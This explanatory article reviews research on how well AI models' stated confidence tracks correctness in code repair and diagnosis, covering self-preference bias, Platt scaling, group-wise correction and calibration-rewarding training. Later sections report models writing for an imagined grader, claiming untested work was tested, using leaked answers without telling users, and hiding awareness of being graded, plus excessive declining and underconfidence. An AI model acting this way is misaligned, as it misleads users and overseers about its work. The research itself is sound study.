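When the patch appeared as the model's own, ratings rose more for wrong patches than for right ones, so they were worse at distinguishing the two. In a related test with insecure code, letting the model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code.

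Just telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. For insecure patches, average ratings typically differed by less than half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Presenting another model's patches as the rater's own earlier message also had little effect on the correctness ratings, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when a model rated work that it had written and that appeared in its own turn of the conversation.

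Anthropic reports what looks like the opposite result for Claude Opus 4.8. It had the model score how safely an agent had behaved in a series of artificial sessions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and named either Claude or another developer's model as the agent. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference for Claude in any of the four versions of the test, which varied whether it was told that it was itself Claude and whether it could reason before scoring. Opus 4.7 had shown a small preference of at most 0.4 points.

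The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Anthropic varied only the stated author. A smaller model had produced all the sessions, so Opus 4.8 never judged its own work. Anthropic chose this design to separate the effect of the label from the model's ability to recognise its own writing. Khullar and colleagues also found that the label had little effect, and their strongest effects came when models judged their own work, which Anthropic did not test. The tasks also differed: one test was about safe behaviour and the other about working code. To find out whether Opus 4.8 has the bias, someone would have to let it write patches and then rate them in all three positions.

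A user can avoid the problem by copying the diagnosis into a new conversation and presenting it as something to check. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly propose showing the model its answer as if the user had written it. This lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked for the model's confidence. When they asked for percentages, ECE fell by 0.179 and average confidence by 0.181, so most of that improvement may come from lower confidence in every option, right or wrong.

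A model can still judge patches poorly in a new conversation. The separate reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58, though their tasks were harder. Correct solutions to SWE-bench problems are also public, so the models that reached 0.99 may have been trained on some of them.

### Platt scaling

The most common formula for correcting confidences with known outcomes is Platt scaling. It works on the log-odds of the stated confidence *p* and has two parameters, a slope *a* and an intercept *b*:

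$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell+b)}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The user fits *a* and *b* by ordinary logistic regression, which finds the values that make the known outcomes most probable. Suppose this gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1.3. A stated 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. Halving the log-odds and then subtracting 1.3 gives −0.61, or a probability of 35%. A stated 95% has log-odds of 2.94, and the same calculation gives 0.17, or 54%.

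| Stated confidence | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected confidence | 21% | 35% | 54% | 73% |

A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the user has to replace it with something like 99.5% first.

The corrected confidences are in the same order as the stated ones, as they would be with any positive slope. A diagnosis at 95% still ranks above one at 80%, so AUROC doesn't change. A slope of zero gives every diagnosis the same confidence. A negative slope reverses the order, and the regression will produce one if the model's stated confidence was higher on average for its wrong diagnoses than for its correct ones.

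### The right scale without the right order

Rathnasuriya and Yang show that correcting confidences afterwards can achieve little when the original confidences carry almost no information. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured confidence by token probabilities. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks in BigCodeBench. Platt scaling of its average token probability reduced the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but giving every program a 6.5% chance of being correct would also have scored 0.061 (0.065 × 0.935). The skill score after scaling was therefore only 0.001.

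The other models showed the same pattern. On MBPP+, a benchmark of 378 easier Python tasks, the best skill score for any model after any correction was 0.041. The researchers fitted each correction on four fifths of the programs and tested it on the rest.

They also tried accepting only the programs with the highest confidence. This helped for CodeLlama on MBPP+, where 66% of its most confident tenth of programs worked, compared with 46% of all its programs. On BigCodeBench, none of the most confident quarter worked, although a random quarter would have included about 19 working programs. CodeLlama's wrong programs had a slightly higher average token probability there than its correct ones (0.956 against 0.943).

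Letting the models decline to answer did not help either. Rathnasuriya and Yang told them to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to reply "I don't know", but the models still tended to write code. When the task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote a program that checks whether it is the sum of two squares.

These results come from small models writing short functions, and token probabilities may carry less information than a number the model states after reviewing its work. Averaging over all tokens may also hide the important ones, because most tokens in a repair copy existing code and a single wrong one can ruin the patch. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five token-based scores across 14 models that repaired bugs, repaired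 vulnerabilities or revised code to address reviewers' comments. The probability of the single least likely token gave the best calibration in all three tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang had tried a score based on the least likely tenth of the tokens, but its skill after correction never exceeded 0.041. A score can therefore be easier to calibrate and still add little information about which programs work.

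### Correcting by group of problems

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every problem, whether it is a sorting function or an encryption scheme. If a model is overconfident about hard problems and underconfident about easy ones, the two errors can cancel out in overall calibration. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, therefore correct confidence separately for groups of problems. They created CALIBRI, a dataset of 171,420 programs from three open-weight models, and grouped the programs by language, length and complexity.

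The simplest version adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each group that a program belongs to:

$$p'=p+\sum_{g}\lambda_g\,g(x)$$

Here *g(x)* is 1 if program *x* belongs to group *g* and 0 otherwise, and *λ_g* is the correction for that group. If the correction for Rust is −0.4, a Rust program at 80% drops below a Python program at 70%. The correction uses the program's group, which the original confidence did not fully reflect, so it can reorder programs and also improve discrimination.

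A more elaborate version repeatedly finds the group and range of confidence with the largest error and corrects that error, until the score on a separate set of problems stops improving. The table compares this version's skill scores with Platt scaling's on LiveCodeBench (recent Python problems) and McEval (problems in 40 programming languages).

| | No correction | Platt scaling | Correction by group |
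|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| McEval, Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| McEval, GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| McEval, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.67 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Programming language was the most useful single type of group. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 75 percentage points before correction and 50 after Platt scaling. Correcting by group reduced it to 19.

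The 0.76 for GPT-OSS probably overstates the benefit. In most of its failures, the model produced no executable code, and code length was one of the grouping criteria. Missing code can be detected without a calibrated confidence. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, Campos and colleagues also report results that exclude such cases. Correction by group still had a skill of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for a simple method that ignores groups.

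Even Platt scaling achieved some skill in this study, unlike in Rathnasuriya and Yang's. One likely reason is that the confidence was averaged over the whole output, including any reasoning before the code. When Campos and colleagues used only the code's tokens, the skill of Platt scaling fell from 0.28 to 0.12.

Lin and colleagues automatically clustered similar pieces of code and fitted a separate Platt scaling to each cluster. This improved calibration more for reviewers' comments than for bugs and vulnerabilities. It may help to group diagnoses by type of claim. The reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl were usually right that there was a bug but seldom right that it was a vulnerability, so no single correction could fit both claims.

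### New projects and few known outcomes

A correction fitted on one project can be wrong for the next. Suppose that 35% of the diagnoses were right where the user fitted the Platt scaling above, but only 10% are right in a new project. If the model's confidences are otherwise distributed as before among right diagnoses and among wrong ones, the log-odds of every corrected confidence should fall by

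$$\ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}-\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}\approx1.58$$

A stated 80% now corresponds to a 10% chance of being correct instead of 35%, and a stated 95% corresponds to 20% instead of 54%. A user who keeps the old correction will be overconfident by 25 and 34 percentage points, respectively. If only the base rate has changed, refitting the correction's intercept is enough.

Often, the base rate isn't the only thing that changes. In the rheumatology study, the model Jev was well calibrated on examination questions but overconfident on descriptions of patients. GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were too low on the examination questions, but it had the highest AUROC among models of its type on the patient descriptions. There were only 52 patient cases, so these differences are uncertain.

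An update to the model can also make a correction useless. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared DeepSeek-Coder before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The AUROC of its token confidence on MBPP+ rose from 0.44, which is worse than chance, to 0.57. Platt scaling fitted to the older version would probably have had a negative slope, so applying it to the newer version would have tended to rank incorrect programs above correct ones.

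Known outcomes are often scarce because someone has to check each diagnosis. If 7 of 20 diagnoses were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 18% to 57%. Dividing the outcomes into groups makes each group's estimate less certain, since 200 outcomes spread evenly over 20 languages leave ten for each.

More flexible methods need more data. Lin and colleagues avoided corrections with many parameters because these overfit to chance patterns in benchmarks of the size usual in software engineering. Campos and colleagues tested a method that adjusts each combination of group and confidence range separately, and its skill score was worse than Platt scaling's in seven of eight comparisons. With only a few dozen outcomes, it is safer to adjust the intercept alone and wait for more outcomes before adjusting the slope or the groups.

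### When to report a suspected fault

How accurate a confidence needs to be depends on what the user does with it. Suppose a report of a real fault saves the team 4 hours, and a false alarm costs it 1 hour. If the probability that the fault is real is *p*, the expected gain from reporting it is

$$4p-1\,(1-p)=5p-1$$

This is positive when *p* is above 20%. In general, if a real fault saves *s* hours and a false alarm costs *c*, reporting is worthwhile when

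$$p>\frac{c}{s+c}$$

If checking a false alarm takes 4 hours instead of 1, the threshold rises to 50%. If a real fault would take up 40 hours later and checking a false alarm still takes 1 hour, the threshold is 2.4%.

The threshold applies to the true probability, so a miscalibrated confidence can turn an expected gain into a loss. At a stated confidence of 80%, the team expects each report to save an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1, or 3 hours. If only 15% of these reports are right, each one instead loses an average of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4, or a quarter of an hour.

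Recalibration would prevent this loss by moving the stated 80% below the threshold. With the slope and intercept from the earlier example, a stated confidence of about 46% is corrected to 20%, so the team could ignore any diagnosis with a lower stated confidence.

Correcting a confidence changes a decision only if it moves a diagnosis across the 20% threshold for reporting. Of the three invented reviewers in the first section, A gave all 100 diagnoses 80% and B gave them all 35%. A team using either reviewer would report everything and gain 35 × 4 − 65 × 1, or 75 hours, even though A is far worse calibrated. With reviewer C, who gave likelier diagnoses higher confidence, the team would report only the 40 diagnoses marked 80%. Thirty of those were right, for a gain of 30 × 4 − 10 × 1, or 110 hours.

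## Training models to state what they know and do not know

Recalibration corrects a model's confidences after the model has stated them, and the user may have to redo it whenever the project or the model changes. A developer can instead try to train the model to state accurate confidences, or to admit that it doesn't know. Whether this works depends on what the training rewards.

### Why guessing pays

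In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers attribute such answers to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from anything else. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The invented wholesaler's change of billing system also follows no pattern, and it doesn't appear in the training data at all.

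Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring method discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never lowers the average score and usually raises it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores a wrong patch the same as no patch, although in practice someone has to review the wrong patch.

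### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold *t* into the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model has two rival diagnoses of a flaky test, a race condition with a probability of 0.6 and an expired cache entry with a probability of 0.3.

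| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, race condition | Expected score, expired entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −6.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above two thirds.)

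This is equivalent to the rule for reporting suspected faults. A team that saves 4 hours by catching a real fault and loses 1 hour to a false alarm should set the threshold at 20%, which means a penalty of a quarter of a point for each false alarm.

Kalai and colleagues argue that leaving the existing benchmarks alone and adding a separate test for invented answers would not be enough, because the many benchmarks that reward guessing would outweigh it. They also argue that the exact confidence threshold matters little if the instructions state it, since one model can then do best at every threshold. This is their reply to the objection that any threshold is arbitrary because errors matter more to some users than to others. Access to a search engine does not remove the problem, because benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

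The proposal suits diagnoses less well than questions about birthdays. A reply can correctly locate a fault in the cache but be wrong about its cause, but the scoring allows only right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues concede that these three categories are incomplete but prefer them to having only two. Their definition of an error also excludes mistakes that depend on context missing from the question, and a lack of local knowledge often causes such mistakes.

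The argument doesn't show how much of models' overconfidence comes from benchmark scoring, since developers can reward other things in training. Anthropic reports correct minus incorrect answers on factual questions, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 often declines to answer such questions, although most benchmarks would reward a guess.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence

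A penalty teaches a model when to say nothing, but a programmer with a failing test may want the best available guess and an honest probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give both. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their method, called RLCR, the model also states a confidence *q*, and the reward is

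$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. If the answer's true probability of being correct is *p*, the expected reward is

$$p-p\,(1-q)^2-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest expected reward, *p*², by stating the true probability. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

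| | Expected reward when stating the true probability | Expected reward when stating 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Race condition (*p* = 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Expired entry (*p* = 0.3) | 0.09 | −0.40 |

Rewarding calibration alone doesn't work. When Damani and colleagues removed the reward for correctness, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was 0%, but its Brier score and expected calibration error were both 0, the best possible score.

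The logarithmic score, another common way to score probabilities, can cause the same problem even when correct answers earn a point, because its penalty has no upper limit. Under this score, a model that reported its honest confidence in the race condition would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07, while one that gave a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model had to predict the next draw from a few earlier ones. After training with the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. The RLCR model kept making real predictions and got 34% right. Training with the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse on factual questions.

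The RLCR reward may have a weakness on hard problems. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. The ordinary reward adds 0.05 in both cases. A model trained mostly on difficult bugs might therefore learn to report low confidence before it learns to find more of the bugs.

### What the training achieved

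Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They trained another copy of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the ordinary reward with RLCR.

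| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, same model | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Five other datasets, same model | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

RLCR barely changed accuracy on the kinds of questions used in training. Unlike Platt scaling, it made the model's confidences better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

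The gains were smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, where RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. A simpler alternative is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict whether its answers are correct. In mathematics, this second model separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78, but on unfamiliar datasets its AUROC was only 0.55. This approach also requires running two models.

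Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward and doubling gives 1, 0 and −1, so this is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The resulting model's confidences were much less well calibrated than RLCR's, with an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA. This makes sense, because the model only has to learn whether its confidence is above or below one half. But the experiment is weak evidence of how well such a model declines questions, because the researchers told it never to decline during the comparison.

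### From short answers to diagnoses

Calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's ECE was still 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar datasets is often high in absolute terms. They also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidences in the different answers, only one of which could be right. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but tended to exceed 1 on other datasets. A model with this fault might report 80% confidence in the race condition in one attempt and 70% in the expired entry in the next.

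Extending this training to diagnosis is a larger step, because all these datasets have short answers that a program or another model can easily compare with a key. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls RLCR a drop-in replacement for the ordinary reward. This seems right for program repair, since a test suite can supply *c*, but the model would then learn the probability that its patch passes the tests. If 80% of its patches pass but only 40% of all its patches rest on a correct diagnosis, a confidence of 80% would earn the highest reward but be 40 percentage points too high for the diagnosis.

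To train on the diagnosis itself, a developer could use a checklist such as the one in *SREGym* and let *c* be the share of points earned. The best confidence to state is then the expected score *μ*, and the expected reward becomes

$$\mu-\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

Suppose a vague diagnosis is certain to earn half of the points, while a specific one has a 60% chance of earning all of them and a 40% chance of earning none. The specific diagnosis has the higher average score (0.6 against 0.5), but its expected reward is only 0.36 (0.6 − 0.24), while the vague one's is 0.5. Training would therefore favour the vague diagnosis. A pass mark would avoid this by making every diagnosis either right or wrong again, but a diagnosis that just missed the mark would then count as completely wrong.

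### Reporting failures without being asked

Many replies contain no probability, so users depend on the model to mention any reason for doubt. In Anthropic's test of coding summaries, described earlier, Opus 4.8 left out an important problem in only 3.7% of cases. The user in this test requests a summary without asking whether anything went wrong, and in some versions praises the work. Some of the problems are design decisions that the user never approved.

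Anthropic considers the improvement genuine but names two limitations. The tested model did not produce the session itself, and the sessions are shorter than many in which models leave things out in practice. The first could matter a good deal, because Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own patches more leniently. Another limitation is that something had gone wrong in every session, so a model that added warnings to every summary, including summaries of good work, would also do well.

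Later models have not improved steadily. In June 2026, Anthropic listed shortcomings of Claude Mythos 5, including a case where it said it had tested its work end to end but had not, and another where it reported a software release as healthy without checking enough. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties, although staff had complained about its overconfident claims.

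In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. In a different test, answers had leaked into the model's coding environment, and Anthropic measured how often the model used them without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did this about as often as earlier models, but Opus 5 did it significantly more often. These results can't be compared directly with the 3.7% for Opus 4.8, which measures omissions from a summary.

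### Writing for the grader

Training on open-ended work requires a grader, often another language model, and the model may learn what the grader accepts instead of what is true. Suppose that 60% of a model's diagnoses are true, and that the grader accepts 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The grader then accepts 65% of all diagnoses (0.57 + 0.08), and the model maximizes its expected RLCR reward by stating 65% confidence. If the model learns to write its false diagnoses more persuasively, so that the grader accepts half of them, the acceptance rate rises to 77%. The expected reward rises from 0.42 to 0.59, and the model learns to state 77% confidence, although still only 60% of its diagnoses are true.

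When Anthropic reviewed Opus 4.8's training, it found that an early version of the model sometimes speculated about how a grader would assess its work, although nothing in the task mentioned one. In one example, the model listed what "the grader probably checks" before deciding whether to include a hashtag in a post it was adding to a business's social media schedule. In another, it had to choose between two equivalent ways of defining a web analytics query and chose the one that seemed easier to defend.

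In both examples, the imagined grader wanted much the same thing as the user, so the speculation did little harm. In a third, more troubling example, a user wanted a lesson on a training website to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might show an earlier date and considered how to satisfy such a grader, instead of pointing out the problem and asking the user what to do. In a diagnosis, the same habit could lead a model to leave out a contradiction that the user needs to know about.

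Anthropic calls these cases concerning because they imply that the model prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. But Anthropic found no clear instances in the final version of Opus 4.8, which also made fewer misleading claims of success than earlier models. This is only limited reassurance, because a model may take graders into account without writing it down. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of which did not appear in the model's written reasoning. It also found that this awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment. When the researchers suppressed it, the model communicated differently in coding tasks.

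None of this shows that graders have taught models to sound more confident. To test whether they have, a developer could have experts check a sample of the diagnoses the grader accepted at different points in training. If the grader accepted a growing share of the false diagnoses, the model would be learning to persuade it.

### Too much doubt

Training against overconfidence could also make a model doubt conclusions that its evidence supports. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases from a forecasting agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2025, the agent had to estimate the probability that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's election for mayor. It noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that turnout in the general election had historically been 1.22 times as high, which gave 1.34 million. It then dismissed this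 ratio as unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

The agent also gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year. It had correctly described how this could happen, with the United States sponsoring a resolution that endorsed its own peace plan, and had cited a precedent. The Council adopted such a resolution in November. In a third case, the agent gave a 10% chance that the American or Venezuelan government would confirm direct talks. Donald Trump called Nicolás Maduro weeks later.

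Schwarz suggests that training against overconfidence could make models unwilling to state justified conclusions, but these cases are weak evidence for that. The cases come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance will happen, and an audit of its worst forecasts would find exactly those. The election estimate was only 3% above the threshold, so the agent's calculation justified a probability somewhat above 50% but not near-certainty. The agent could just as well be called overconfident that nothing would change, as with the biological hypotheses that models rated too low.

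In another of Schwarz's examples, the agent was overconfident in the ordinary sense. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, and the peso lost about 5%. The agent wrote seven paragraphs about why the peso might fall and only one bullet point about how an election result could support it, as one did. The agent's final probability also sometimes didn't follow from its own analysis, which was the more consistent problem. A user who reads only the probability can't notice this.

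There is less evidence of needless doubt in technical work. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell to 17% when three quarters of the work was done, but 27% of its patches worked. Such doubt can be harmful. If a model gives 15% confidence to diagnoses that are right 40% of the time, a team with a reporting threshold of 20% would ignore them all and lose an average of one hour for each (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1).

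Opus 4.8's answers to factual questions show how hard it can be to tell whether a model is too cautious. It gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.7, but its net score (correct minus incorrect answers) was about the same, so it probably gave up about one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided. If a model declines 20 more questions and would have got 10 of them right, its net score doesn't change. Its score would rise by 20 points with Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, but fall by 7.5 with a penalty of a quarter of a point. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, by contrast, declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, and that its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.
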